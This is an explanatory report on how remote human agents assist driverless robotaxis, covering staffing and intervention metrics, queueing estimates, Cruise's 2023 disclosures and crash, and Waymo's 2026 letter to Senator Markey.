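# Remote Assistance Staffing and Intervention Reporting in Robotaxi Fleets

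## What remote assistance is and how it is measured

Robotaxis are taxis that operate without a human driver. Waymo, a sister company of Google, and Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, run fleets of them in American cities, as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise once did. The hardware and software that drives such a car is its automated driving system, or "the system" for short. It performs the dynamic driving task, which consists of steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road from moment to moment. Sometimes the system cannot identify something it has detected or work out how to get past it. Remote assistance is the information or advice that a person in a remote centre then sends in reply to a question from the car. Waymo calls this person an agent, and Zoox calls them a tactician.

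How often cars need remote assistance, and how many people are available to provide it, affects what "autonomous" means for these fleets and whether they can cost less to run than taxis with drivers. In February 2026, United States Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies questions like these. Their replies describe how remote assistance works far more fully than they report figures. All seven said that their vehicles stay safe without an agent's help. For example, a driverless truck from the developer Aurora should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers its request for help, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026).

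### The life of a request

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of road workers setting out cones in an unusual pattern. The system cannot determine whether the cones close a lane or only shift it, so the car slows or stops and sends a request asking which lane they close. The request goes to an available agent who is certified for that kind of question. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the sensors have detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene came about.

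The session, which is the time the agent spends connected to the car and handling its request, may involve only a single answer. In harder scenes, Waymo's agents can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, draw a path for it. At Motional, another developer, the car stops and sends its own plan with the request. The agent approves the plan or suggests a different one, such as two successive lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area.

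The system keeps driving while it waits for the agent's advice. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the time the agent spends reading and typing. In the vast majority of cases, according to the same letter, the system resolves the question without help before the agent answers. This can happen, for example, when a delivery van moves off and clears the lane.

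When advice arrives, the system compares it with current sensor data. In a video published by Waymo, a car holds back from a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it, then proceeds once the road is clear. The software can check a suggested path against the obstacles around it, but an answer to a question is harder to check because the car requests information it lacks. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin sent a request to confirm whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. An agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were out, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board.

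After the session, the agent returns to a shared pool and takes the next request from any car. If the agent's advice does not help, the car stays in a minimal risk condition (a stable stopped state, such as parked at the kerb) until a roadside crew arrives to drive it away.

### Assistance, driving and the rest of the work

The usual definitions come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard known as J3016. It defines remote assistance as information or advice that a remote person gives a driverless car so that it can continue its trip when its driving system meets a situation it cannot manage. In one of its examples, a car stops for an object in its lane that looks too large to drive over. A remote person sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed.

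In practice, remote assistance covers slightly more than the definition. Waymo's cars also send requests as an extra safeguard when the system could confidently proceed without help. Some requests are only for an agent to check whether a car is occupied or clean.

In remote driving, by contrast, the distant person performs some or all of the dynamic driving task in real time and can overrule the system. Many people call this teleoperation, a term not used in J3016 because writers use it inconsistently. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) illustrates the difference with a car passing an obstacle. If a remote person drives the car past the obstacle, the system counts as Level 3 on SAE's scale of automation, meaning it relies on a human ready to take over. If the person sends instructions and the car passes the obstacle itself, that is remote assistance, and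 the system can count as Level 4, which needs no such human within its operating area.

Remote assistance is hard to distinguish from remote driving when an agent draws a path. J3016 lists manoeuvre planning as part of the dynamic driving task, yet one of its examples of remote assistance is a person supplying a new path around roadworks. This still counts as assistance because the system does all the steering and braking and can delay following the path or refuse to follow it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records that a United Nations working group reached no consensus on definitions. A later proposal there describes support for "tactical functions" while the system performs the entire driving task. The industry's best practice, AVSC (2023), also separates guidance from direct control. Waymo (2025) announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited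 its programme against industry standards.

A safety driver, unlike a remote agent, sits in the car during testing and can take over at any moment. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, describe this as a one-to-one pairing of people and cars at all times, which saves no labour however good the software becomes. Remote agents save labour because they share responsibility for the fleet. The two are also reported differently. California counts a disengagement when a test car leaves autonomous mode because of a technology failure or a safety concern, so an agent's answer to a car that keeps driving itself does not count.

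J3016 treats remote assistance as one of many fleet tasks, alongside dispatching cars, helping riders, dealing with the police, towing, cleaning and repair. It separates remote assistance from dispatching even where one person does both jobs. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* also distinguishes it from customer support and remote monitoring. These definitions separate tasks, but a headcount can include people who do several of them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), for example, includes the Event Response Team in its figure for agents on duty. This team, made up of Waymo's most senior agents, responds to collisions, talks to riders and police, and arranges towing.

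### Five measures

**Requests per mile** is the number of questions cars send divided by the miles they drive. It includes questions that resolve themselves, precautionary questions and cleanliness checks, so it overstates how much humans help. A developer can also lower the rate by making the software slower to send requests, without improving its driving. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told AutoVision News that frequent calls might be a problem for economies of scale but not for safety. He sees more danger in a car that is "driving confused without realizing it" and doesn't call. A fleet with a very low request rate could still have this problem.

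**Sessions per mile** counts only requests that an agent connects to and handles. It comes closer to measuring the amount of help given, but a one-word answer counts the same as a path around a fire engine. If the centre has too few people and cars free themselves before an agent connects, the rate falls even though passengers wait longer. Neither rate shows what the help was for. Motional reports in its letter that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. Without totals, outsiders cannot tell from these shares how far the amount of help has fallen.

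**Share of driving time assisted** is the total length of all sessions divided by the time the cars spend driving. It does not show how often sessions occur, since 1% could mean 36 seconds in every hour or six minutes once in ten hours. It also leaves out response time, the wait between a request and an agent's answer. The share does not measure how autonomous a car is, though it is easily mistaken for such a measure. A car that has an agent's help for 1% of its driving time might be unable to finish most of its trips without it.

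**Vehicles per agent** is the number of cars in service divided by the number of agents on duty at the same moment. Waymo's published figures of about 70 agents on duty and 3,000 vehicles give about 43 vehicles per agent, but this overstates the ratio because 3,000 is the size of the whole fleet, and some of those cars will have been charging or parked. Counting all employed agents instead of those on duty would understate it, because staffing one seat day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, or more than four people on 40-hour weeks. Even a correct ratio does not show how busy the agents are or how long the cars wait.

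**All staff per vehicle** includes everyone who keeps the fleet running, such as rider support, roadside crews, mechanics and cleaners. It is the figure to compare with an ordinary taxi firm's payroll. It is little use for measuring how much help the cars need with driving, because a car that never needed an agent would still need cleaning. The figure also depends heavily on whom the company counts, and contractors are easy to leave out.

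### How many agents a fleet needs

One formula connects these measures to staffing:

average number of busy agents = cars in service × sessions per car-hour × handling time in hours

Handling time is how long one session occupies an agent. The number of sessions per car-hour equals the number of sessions per mile multiplied by average speed, so a fleet that averages 12 miles an hour and has one session every six miles has two sessions per car-hour.

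Suppose a hypothetical fleet has 1,000 cars in service, two sessions per car-hour and a handling time of 30 seconds. The cars generate 2,000 sessions an hour, which take 16.7 hours of agent time, so about 17 agents are busy on average. The share of driving time assisted gives the same result. Each car is assisted for one minute in the hour, or 1/60 of the time, and 1/60 of 1,000 cars is 16.7.

Seventeen agents on duty would still be far too few because requests arrive unevenly. Agents receive 25 requests in some minutes and 45 in others, and they cannot save idle time from a quiet minute for a busy one. The standard call-centre formula estimates the effect on the invented fleet, assuming that requests arrive randomly and independently and that handling times vary around the 30-second average.

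| Agents on duty | Vehicles per agent | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 59 | 91% | 82 seconds |
| 20 | 50 | 34% | 3 seconds |
| 25 | 40 | 4% | 0.1 seconds |

With 16 agents, the queue would keep growing. Staffing eight agents above the average load cuts the wait from more than a minute to almost none, but agents are then idle for a third of their shift. The table also shows that a company could raise its vehicles per agent from 40 to 59 without changing its cars, by letting passengers wait longer.

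The weakness of this estimate is its assumption that cars request help independently. A parade, a flood or a traffic-light failure can prompt many cars to send requests at once. If 200 of the 1,000 cars did so on top of normal traffic, 25 agents would need about 12 minutes to clear the backlog, and longer if the unusual scenes took more than 30 seconds each. Daw and colleagues analysed such batches mathematically. They modelled a design in which each car in difficulty sends many simulated versions of the road ahead to many people at once, but they note that the analysis also applies to disasters. In their model, the number of agents has to grow in proportion to the size of the batch, and they calculate the probability that a centre runs out of people. They still found remote centres substantially more efficient than safety drivers.

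Suppose a second invented fleet also has 1,000 cars, but each car needs a session only once every five hours, and each session lasts five minutes. The formula again gives 16.7 busy agents, and cars are again assisted for one minute in every sixty of driving. Yet cars in the second fleet get stuck much less often than those in the first, and their problems are more serious. With 20 agents on duty, the average wait is 3 seconds in the first fleet and 30 in the second, because each busy agent in the second takes ten times as long to come free. A low ratio of staff to cars can result from either rare or short sessions, and the ratio alone does not show which.

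Staffing estimates depend heavily on their inputs. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites a calculation by Goodall that about 19,000 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States. The calculation assumes that each car sends one request every 397 hours of driving and that each request takes five minutes, so one constantly busy agent could cover about 4,760 moving cars, compared with 60 in the invented fleet. But the 397-hour figure comes from Waymo's 2018 disengagements in California, which were cases of test cars leaving autonomous mode. Cars send requests for many less serious reasons, so the true workload could be many times larger.

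Better inputs are hard to get. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies declined to tell Markey how often their agents step in. May Mobility argued in its letter that companies do not measure these things in a standard way and that the numbers could mislead. That is a fair objection to disclosing requests per mile, but a weaker reason for withholding session minutes and the number of agents on duty, each of which means much the same thing at any company.

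## Cruise: the figures disclosed in 2023

In November 2023, Cruise publicly answered much the same question that seven companies declined to answer for Senator Markey more than two years later, which was how often their agents step in. Cruise was going through the worst weeks in its history, and it released its figures only after a newspaper had published others. Together, the two sets of figures cover enough of the work that outsiders can check one figure against another.

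### How the figures came out

One of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street on 2 October 2023, and California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise had already stopped its driverless service when *The New York Times* reported in early November that an operations staff of about 1.5 workers per vehicle had supported the cars. Two people familiar with the operation told the paper that these workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* quotes the paper's description of staff acting "to remotely control a car" that had signalled a problem, and concludes that the cars were not driving themselves all the time.

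Kyle Vogt, Cruise's founder and chief executive, replied that weekend on the discussion site Hacker News. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* summarizes his reply, and a reader copied the full text into the comments there. Vogt wrote that agents were assisting the cars 2–4% of the time on average "in complex urban environments". He said the *Times* figure was the rate at which cars opened sessions, which they often did before they were certain of needing help, and that in many cases they resolved the problem before a person looked at it. In many sessions the car only needed confirmation that it could proceed, while some took longer and involved guiding the car through a tricky situation.

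The broadcaster CNBC then put its own questions to Cruise, and a spokesperson supplied the remaining figures.

| Measure | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driverless time assisted | 2–4% | Vogt, then Cruise's spokesperson |
| Distance between sessions | 4–5 miles | Cruise's spokesperson |
| Sessions answered within 3 seconds | More than 98% | Cruise's spokesperson |
| Vehicles per agent | 15–20 | Cruise's spokesperson |
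| All operations staff per vehicle | About 1.5 | *The New York Times* |

Cruise's figure of four to five miles, which it presented as a correction, lies within the newspaper's range. The disagreement was over the word "intervene". The spokesperson said that agents did not control the cars but gave them "wayfinding intel", for instance when construction blocked the planned path or the system could not identify an object. According to Vogt, the count also includes requests that no agent dealt with, though Cruise never said how many. In *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that Cruise might simply be very careful and that many interventions might be minor. He complained that nobody outside the companies could tell, because they had disclosed almost nothing about what remote staff did or how the cars would manage without them.

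The share of driving time in which Cruise's cars relied on people had apparently risen. In September 2022 it was less than 1%, according to GM Authority's *Remote Human Supervision May Be Required For Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). A year later it was at least twice as high. Cruise was expanding into new cities during that year, which could have produced more unfamiliar scenes per hour. It may also have calculated the two figures differently, since Vogt limited the later one to complex urban driving. Without the underlying totals, the rise is weak evidence that the software had worsened.

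### Why both staffing figures can be true

The ratio of 1.5 workers per car appears to include everyone who worked on the fleet, while the ratio of one agent per 15 or 20 cars counts agents on duty at one moment, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict.

One agent for every 15 to 20 cars is 0.05 to 0.07 agents on duty per car. Staffing one position around the clock takes about 4.2 people, so Cruise would have had to employ 0.21 to 0.28 agents per car, and somewhat more to cover holidays and training. That leaves about 1.2 of the 1.5 workers per car for other jobs. Vogt believed the newspaper's number included people who cleaned, charged and maintained the cars. Still other workers appear in records of the October crash. "Driverless Support Specialists" reached the scene within 10 to 15 minutes, and a second pair followed with colleagues from operations and a safety escalation team.

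The two figures are arithmetically compatible, but that does not confirm either one. Vogt qualified his account of what the newspaper had counted with "I believe," and Cruise published no breakdown of its staff by job.

If the 1.5 workers per car each worked 40 hours a week, each car used 60 hours of labour a week. An ordinary taxi needs one hour of a driver's time for every hour on the road, plus cleaning and repairs. Any labour saving therefore depended on how many hours a Cruise car was in service. At 100 hours a week, it would have needed much less labour than a taxi. At 40 hours, it would have needed more labour than a taxi does, not counting the taxi's cleaning and repairs.

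### Checking the figures against each other

Multiplying vehicles per agent by the share of time assisted gives the share of a shift that an average agent spends in sessions. Fifteen cars at 2% would keep an agent busy 30% of the time, and 20 cars at 4% would do so 80% of the time. This assumes that an agent handles one car at a time and is occupied for the whole session, and that Cruise counted only agents on duty and cars on the road.

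Estimating the length of a session requires the average speed, which Cruise did not give. At an assumed 10 miles an hour, including stops, a car takes 24 to 30 minutes to cover four to five miles. The average session would then have lasted roughly 30 to 70 seconds, since 2% of 24 minutes is 29 seconds and 4% of 30 minutes is 72 seconds. At 15 miles an hour, the range is 19 to 48 seconds.

Either range is long for a request that takes a few seconds to confirm, so the difficult sessions must have been much longer than average. Suppose the average was 50 seconds and four-fifths of sessions took five seconds each. The remaining fifth would then have averaged almost four minutes and used more than 90% of the agents' time. An agent's hour would also have been broken up, because at 10 miles an hour, 15 to 20 cars open 30 to 50 sessions an hour, or one every 72 to 120 seconds.

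The response times make the upper end of the 30–80% range unlikely. Suppose Cruise had 400 cars on the road, the driverless fleet that the *Times* described, and 20 agents on duty. If cars needed help 4% of the time, the agents would be busy 80% of the time and, by the standard call-centre formula, would answer only about 79% of sessions within three seconds. If cars needed help 3% of the time, the agents would be busy 60% of the time and would answer just over 98% of sessions within three seconds. A centre with fewer agents would need more idle time per agent to respond as quickly. With 200 cars and 10 agents, also busy 60% of the time, the share answered within three seconds would fall to about 92%.

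If Cruise's response figure was right, its agents probably spent at least 40% of their time waiting for a session. That fits Vogt's statement that the company was "intentionally over staffed" to handle local bursts of requests. The formula does not account for such bursts, which would require even more spare agents.

At the assumed speed, 400 cars would open 800 to 1,000 sessions an hour, so even with 98% answered within three seconds, up to 20 an hour could take longer. Cruise did not say how long those cars waited. The figure may also leave out cars that could not reach the centre at all, such as the Cruise cars that stalled in August 2023 after losing their connections. A session answered within three seconds was not necessarily resolved in that time.

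### Would fewer sessions have saved much money?

Vogt argued that 2–4% was already low enough that "there isn't a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further". This was correct for the fleet Cruise had. Assuming an agent cost $30 an hour including overheads (Cruise published no wages), one agent for every 15 to 20 cars would cost $1.50 to $2 per car-hour, or 15 to 20 cents a mile at 10 miles an hour. Halving the need for help would save at most half of that.

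For 400 cars running day and night, the agents would cost $14,400 to $19,200 a day. Cruise reported losing $5 million a day in the second quarter of 2022 (Scott, 2022, *Self-Driving Cars May Always Need Human Attention, Cruise CEO Says*). The company partly blamed high labour costs, but remote assistance on this scale would have accounted for less than 0.4% of the loss. *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* also argues that requests for help a few times an hour do not hurt commercial viability.

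Cruise, however, was planning for a far larger business. At the same ratio and hourly cost, 10,000 cars running around the clock would need 500 to 667 agents on duty, at $131 million to $175 million a year. Halving that expense would free enough money to pay many engineers. The wage bill also excludes the effects of each session on other people, such as the passenger in the stopped car and those in the traffic behind it.

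A year before the *Times* story, Cruise was already describing remote help as a lasting part of its service, for reasons besides cost. When the question of removing people altogether came up in September 2022, Vogt replied, "Why?" GM Authority quotes Vogt as saying that a person on call gave customers peace of mind, and "I don't know why I'd ever want to get rid of that."

### Would a larger fleet have needed fewer agents per car?

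Vogt also predicted that a larger fleet could handle bursts of requests with fewer agents per car. Queueing theory supports this up to a point. Random peaks and lulls partly cancel out in a large fleet, so the number of spare agents needed grows more slowly than the number of cars. The table below assumes that cars need help 3% of the time, that sessions average 50 seconds, and that the centre must answer at least 98% of requests within three seconds.

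| Cars in service | Agents busy on average | Agents needed on duty | Vehicles per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.2 | 5 | 8 |
| 400 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| 4,000 | 120 | About 140 | About 29 |

The first tenfold increase in the fleet raises vehicles per agent from 8 to 20, and the second only from 20 to 29. The ratio cannot pass 33 however large the fleet grows, because at that point every agent is always busy. The limit is 50 if cars need help 2% of the time, and 25 if they need it 4% of the time. Beyond a few thousand cars, a company can improve the ratio much further only by reducing the time cars need help. Vogt's two claims are therefore in tension, because as the fleet grows, there is less left to gain from pooling agents and more to gain from reducing assisted time.

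Vogt's prediction was sound for expansion into new places but much less certain for growth within one city, because a single event can confuse many cars at once. A street fair that confuses 20 cars takes the same number of agents whether the company has 400 cars or 4,000, provided the additional cars are in other cities. If Cruise had put ten times as many cars on the same San Francisco streets, the fair might have confused 200 of them, and the larger fleet would have needed about as many agents per car as the smaller one.

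### What remote staff saw and did on 2 October 2023

Figures for routine sessions are of little use for understanding emergencies. The fullest account of how Cruise's remote centre handled one is the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation report, which Cruise filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. The filing also includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

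At about 9:29 pm, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian near Market and Fifth Streets and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles an hour and stopped 1.78 seconds later, but for less than a tenth of a second. Its collision software had wrongly placed her at the side of the car, and it was programmed to pull over after a minor side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the system from accepting that it could stop there. It drove on for about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles an hour, with the pedestrian underneath. It made its final stop 8.8 seconds after first hitting her, once the system had detected a mismatch in wheel speeds and treated it as a malfunction.

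The car had meanwhile alerted Cruise's remote centre in Scottsdale, Arizona. According to Fortune (2024), agents paid by the hour monitored the fleet there around the clock, from cubicles with three screens each. The car sent them a three-second video clip with sound. Fortune reports that the car had already begun to pull over by the time the clip appeared.

Quinn Emanuel could not establish exactly what the agents saw. A Cruise employee interviewed members of the remote team on 10 and 12 October. According to the notes, one agent said that the pedestrian landed on the bonnet and that "You could see and hear the bumps", and another said that the car "was already pulling over to the side". The lawyers learned of these two agents only after Cruise's mass redundancies in December. One declined an interview and the other did not reply, so the notes remain second-hand evidence.

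Accounts also differ on when the agents connected. Gil West, Cruise's chief operating officer, wrote in a message that the car moved "before RA connection" (RA is remote assistance), according to Luu's detailed notes on the investigation report. A few hours earlier, Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, had written that it moved during the first remote session. On 16 October, Cruise told the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that remote assistance was connected at the time. Both versions could be true if the data link opened before an agent began to handle the session, but the investigation did not settle the point.

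There is no evidence that an agent told the car to move. Cruise told the DMV that the car had decided to move by itself and that the agents' input came after the final stop. Notes for an earlier meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, attributed the "minor collision" classification to remote assistance, but Exponent traced the mistake to the car's software. The timing supports Exponent's account, because the car started to pull over only 1.83 seconds after the impact.

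An agent would have had very little chance to prevent the dragging. Cruise later said that 98% of sessions were answered within three seconds. An agent who took the full three seconds would have had less than six seconds left to understand the scene and stop the car, and playing the clip would have taken half of that. Exponent concluded that an alert driver in the car would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Remote agents' fast answers to routine questions, such as those about traffic cones, could not replace such a driver, and the safety of the manoeuvre depended on software that had misread the collision.

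The agents' documented work began after the car had stopped. They confirmed the collision, and at about 9:37 pm one of them spoke through the car to the emergency crew, who repeatedly asked that the car stay where it was. Firefighters then freed the pedestrian with heavy rescue tools.

The agents could have helped Cruise understand the crash that night, but Quinn Emanuel found no sign that anyone at the company spoke to them about it until the interviews more than a week later. Wood worked out from the remote centre's data that the car had probably dragged the pedestrian, and posted this in a company chat channel at 3:45 am. More than 100 employees knew of the dragging before Cruise met its regulators later that morning.

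### The suspension and the end of the service

At the meetings with NHTSA and the DMV on 3 October, Cruise's staff tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, and planned to answer questions about it. But Wood's internet connection kept failing, and no one from Cruise mentioned what the officials might have missed. At the NHTSA meeting, an official asked whether remote assistance could detect that a pedestrian was trapped. Wood said yes, but did not add that the car had moved with the pedestrian beneath it.

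The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the car's behaviour raised doubts about how others in the fleet would respond to pedestrians and that Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement. Cruise maintained that it had shown officials the full video, but they did not believe they had seen it. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the video or tried to, and found no proof that it intended to deceive. The law firm still held Cruise responsible for not explaining the dragging in words, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

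Cruise grounded and recalled its entire fleet of nearly 1,000 vehicles (Michigan Public, 2023). Vogt left in mid-November, within two weeks of the Hacker News reply, and in December the company cut 24% of its workforce. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market. San Francisco had been the first city where two rival driverless taxi companies operated side by side, according to *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale* (Parker, Guerrero and Melendez, 2025). Cruise closed before it could run the larger fleet that Vogt's staffing forecast depended on.

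## Waymo: about 70 agents for 3,000 cars

On 17 February 2026, Waymo sent Senator Markey a ten-page letter about how it answers its cars' requests, and it published the main figures on its website the same day. About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time. The fleet of 3,000 vehicles, about three times as large as the one Cruise recalled in 2023, drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Waymo had kept such numbers confidential until that week, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*.

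These figures put an upper limit on how much help the agents gave. Waymo declined to disclose the actual amount. California data from later in 2026 provide a rough lower limit, which is far below the upper one.

### How Waymo organises its agents

The agents work at centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, with about half in each country. If one centre has an outage, the others automatically take over its work, and Waymo can call in more agents. An average centre would have 17 or 18 agents on duty, so the other three need some spare capacity to handle its requests during an outage.

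According to Waymo's letter, agents answer requests that software assigns to them and do not monitor cars continuously. No agent is assigned particular cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) described the 70 agents as "overseeing some 3,000 robotaxis", which could give the impression that each one watches 43 cars on a screen.

Each agent's account gives access only to the tools for the types of request the agent is certified to handle. Training for each level includes lectures on how the driving system works, shadowing, simulations that replay recorded events, and supervised work with live cars. Waymo measures agents' correctness and handling time but gives no results for either in its letter. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and needs remedial training before returning to live work. All agents retrain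 and recertify every six months.

Certification makes the pool of agents less efficient by dividing it. Suppose that 70 agents are busy 86% of the time with sessions averaging 30 seconds. If every agent can take any request, about 15% of requests have to wait, according to the standard call-centre formula. If Waymo splits the agents into two groups of 35, each handling half the requests, about 28% have to wait, and the average wait across all requests rises from 0.4 to 1.7 seconds. That is still short, and Waymo can reduce it by letting senior agents take simple requests too. Dividing the pool reduces efficiency more when one group is small, as the Event Response Team may be.

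The team's members, all in the United States, handle the most complex tasks. After a crash, they document the scene with photographs, police reports and sensor logs, which Waymo uses in its reports to regulators. A crash could therefore occupy an agent far longer than a routine question. Waymo has not said how many of the 70 agents on duty belong to the team.

The figure of 70 appears to exclude other staff. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Waymo (2026) describes a Rider Support team that contacts passengers when the software detects an interrupted trip. The filing also describes a round-the-clock team of incident managers who can call on more than 100 specialists.

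The letter lists typical shifts as 5 am to 2 pm, 1 pm to 10 pm and 9 pm to 6 am. Each lasts nine hours and overlaps the next by one, so staffing one position around the clock takes 27 scheduled staff hours a day, including breaks.

### What the 2025 audit covered

TÜV SÜD audited the remote assistance programme over several months in 2025. The auditors reviewed training and cybersecurity, and spent several days observing work at one of the centres. They also checked whether the agents' activities counted as remote assistance rather than remote driving. They concluded that Waymo's policies and practices followed the best practice of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. Waymo believes it was the first company to undergo such an audit.

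The outside auditor used a standard developed by the industry. Aurora, a member of the consortium, told Markey that it had "led the charge" to create clear definitions of remote assistance. An audit against this standard is good evidence that Waymo has written procedures and trains its agents to follow them, but much weaker evidence that the agents answer correctly or that enough of them are on duty. Waymo's announcement of the results contains no error rate, response time or staffing level. Waymo published it in November 2025, a month before a power outage in San Francisco overloaded the agents and two months before one of them gave the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin.

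### From checking a cabin to moving a car

The simplest requests, such as checking whether a car is occupied or clean, have little to do with driving. For the most complex ones, an agent suggests a path. In Waymo's video of a car waiting for a cyclist, the car later reverses to make space, and the agent proposes that it merge back onto the road. Waymo says it tests every software release to confirm that the system rejects unsafe paths.

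Agents also confirm collisions. Waymo designed collision alerts to reach an agent in about 100 milliseconds, but the car pulls over whether or not anyone confirms the collision. This protects passengers if the connection fails. The software therefore controls the car's first movement after a crash, as it did when the Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it. The letter does not explain how Waymo's system identifies crashes after which the car should not move.

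One tool comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped on a high-speed road and isn't fully on the shoulder, a specially trained member of the Event Response Team can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph. The car travels a short distance with its steering at a fixed angle until it is out of the traffic lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

Waymo describes the tool as an additional safeguard and maintains that nobody can start driving its cars remotely. The agent does not steer continuously, but prompting a stopped car to creep forward at a set angle gives a person more direct influence over its motion than suggesting a path does. The letter also does not say whether the system can refuse the prompt or brake for an obstacle in its way. Without those details, it is hard to tell whether the tool counts as assistance or driving. The low speed and short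 distance limit the harm it could do, and a car stuck partly in a freeway lane is already in considerable danger.

### Latency is only part of the wait

Latency is the time information takes to travel between a car and an agent. Waymo reports a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A car moving at 65 mph covers 14 feet in 150 milliseconds and 24 feet in 250. At 2 mph, it covers 5 inches in 150 milliseconds, so the tool for clearing a lane can work with a delay that would make remote driving on a freeway dangerous.

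For ordinary advice, latency is a minor part of the wait. The request has to reach a free agent, who then has to understand the scene and enter an answer. If this takes five seconds, the total is 5.3 seconds with an American centre and 5.5 seconds with one in the Philippines. When too many requests arrive at once, the wait for a free agent can grow to minutes without any change in latency.

Waymo argues that latency depends much more on the route through the network than on distance, because its two American centres have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replied that latency is two-thirds higher for the overseas centres. For the Philippines, Markey's office has the stronger argument. Signals in optical fibre travel about 125 miles per millisecond, so they need almost 60 milliseconds to cover the roughly 7,300 miles from Los Angeles to Manila, even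 by the shortest possible route. Distance therefore accounts for more than half of the extra 100 milliseconds. Waymo has the stronger case on whether the extra latency matters, since a tenth of a second each way adds little to an answer that takes several seconds.

A more serious gap is that Waymo gave medians when Markey had asked for worst cases, so its answer doesn't show how slow the slowest connections are. Waymo also gave no figure for the full time from request to advice, while Cruise at least stated what share of sessions its agents answered within three seconds. Waymo says its cars are designed to find a safe place to pull over if they cannot keep a stable connection.

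### The upper limit on help

The ratio of about 43 vehicles per agent is outsiders' arithmetic. Waymo has not endorsed it, and its letter lists operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential.

Keeping 70 seats filled all 168 hours of the week takes 11,760 agent-hours. At four million miles and 400,000 rides a week, that is about 340 miles and 34 rides per agent-hour. Filling the seats takes 294 people working 40-hour weeks, or about 350 if a sixth of their paid time goes to leave, breaks and training. The number on duty is easily mistaken for the number employed. Hawkins (2026) had to correct this point in *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*, and added that Waymo had not disclosed its total number of agents.

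An agent who handles 30-second sessions without a pause completes 120 in an hour. Over 340 miles, that is one session every 2.8 miles, or about 3.5 per ride. This is the highest rate of 30-second sessions that 70 agents could have handled, and the actual rate could have been much lower. The table gives the average distance between sessions that would match Waymo's staffing under other assumptions.

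| Average handling time | Agents always busy | Agents busy half the time | Agents busy a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2.8 miles | 5.7 miles | 28 miles |
| 2 minutes | 11 miles | 23 miles | 113 miles |
| 5 minutes | 28 miles | 57 miles | 283 miles |

A rate of one session every 28 miles appears twice, once with agents who are idle for most of their shift and once with agents who never get a break. Neither extreme is plausible, but excluding both still leaves a wide range of possible rates, and sessions shorter than 30 seconds would widen it further.

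Waymo's weekly mileage gives a better estimate of cars per agent than the fleet-size figure of 43, which includes cars that are not moving. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles driven each hour across the fleet. If cars average 15 mph, including stops, about 1,590 are driving at any given time on average, or 23 per agent. The ratio would be 34 at 10 mph and 17 at 20 mph. The number of cars in service is higher than the number driving, because some wait for passengers without moving. Even so, Waymo's staffing may have been much closer to Cruise's one agent for every 15 to 20 cars than the headline figures imply.

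Agent time per mile is a fairer way to compare the two companies. Waymo's 70 agents could supply at most 10.6 seconds of help per mile. Cruise's cars needed help for 2–4% of their driving time, or about 7 to 14 seconds per mile at 10 mph. If Waymo's agents were idle 40% of the time, as Cruise's probably were, they gave about 6 seconds per mile, slightly less than Cruise's lowest figure. This difference is only weak evidence that Waymo's cars are more independent, because Cruise's percentage applied to complex urban streets, while Waymo's mileage includes freeways, where a car covers a mile in about a minute and rarely meets a blocked lane.

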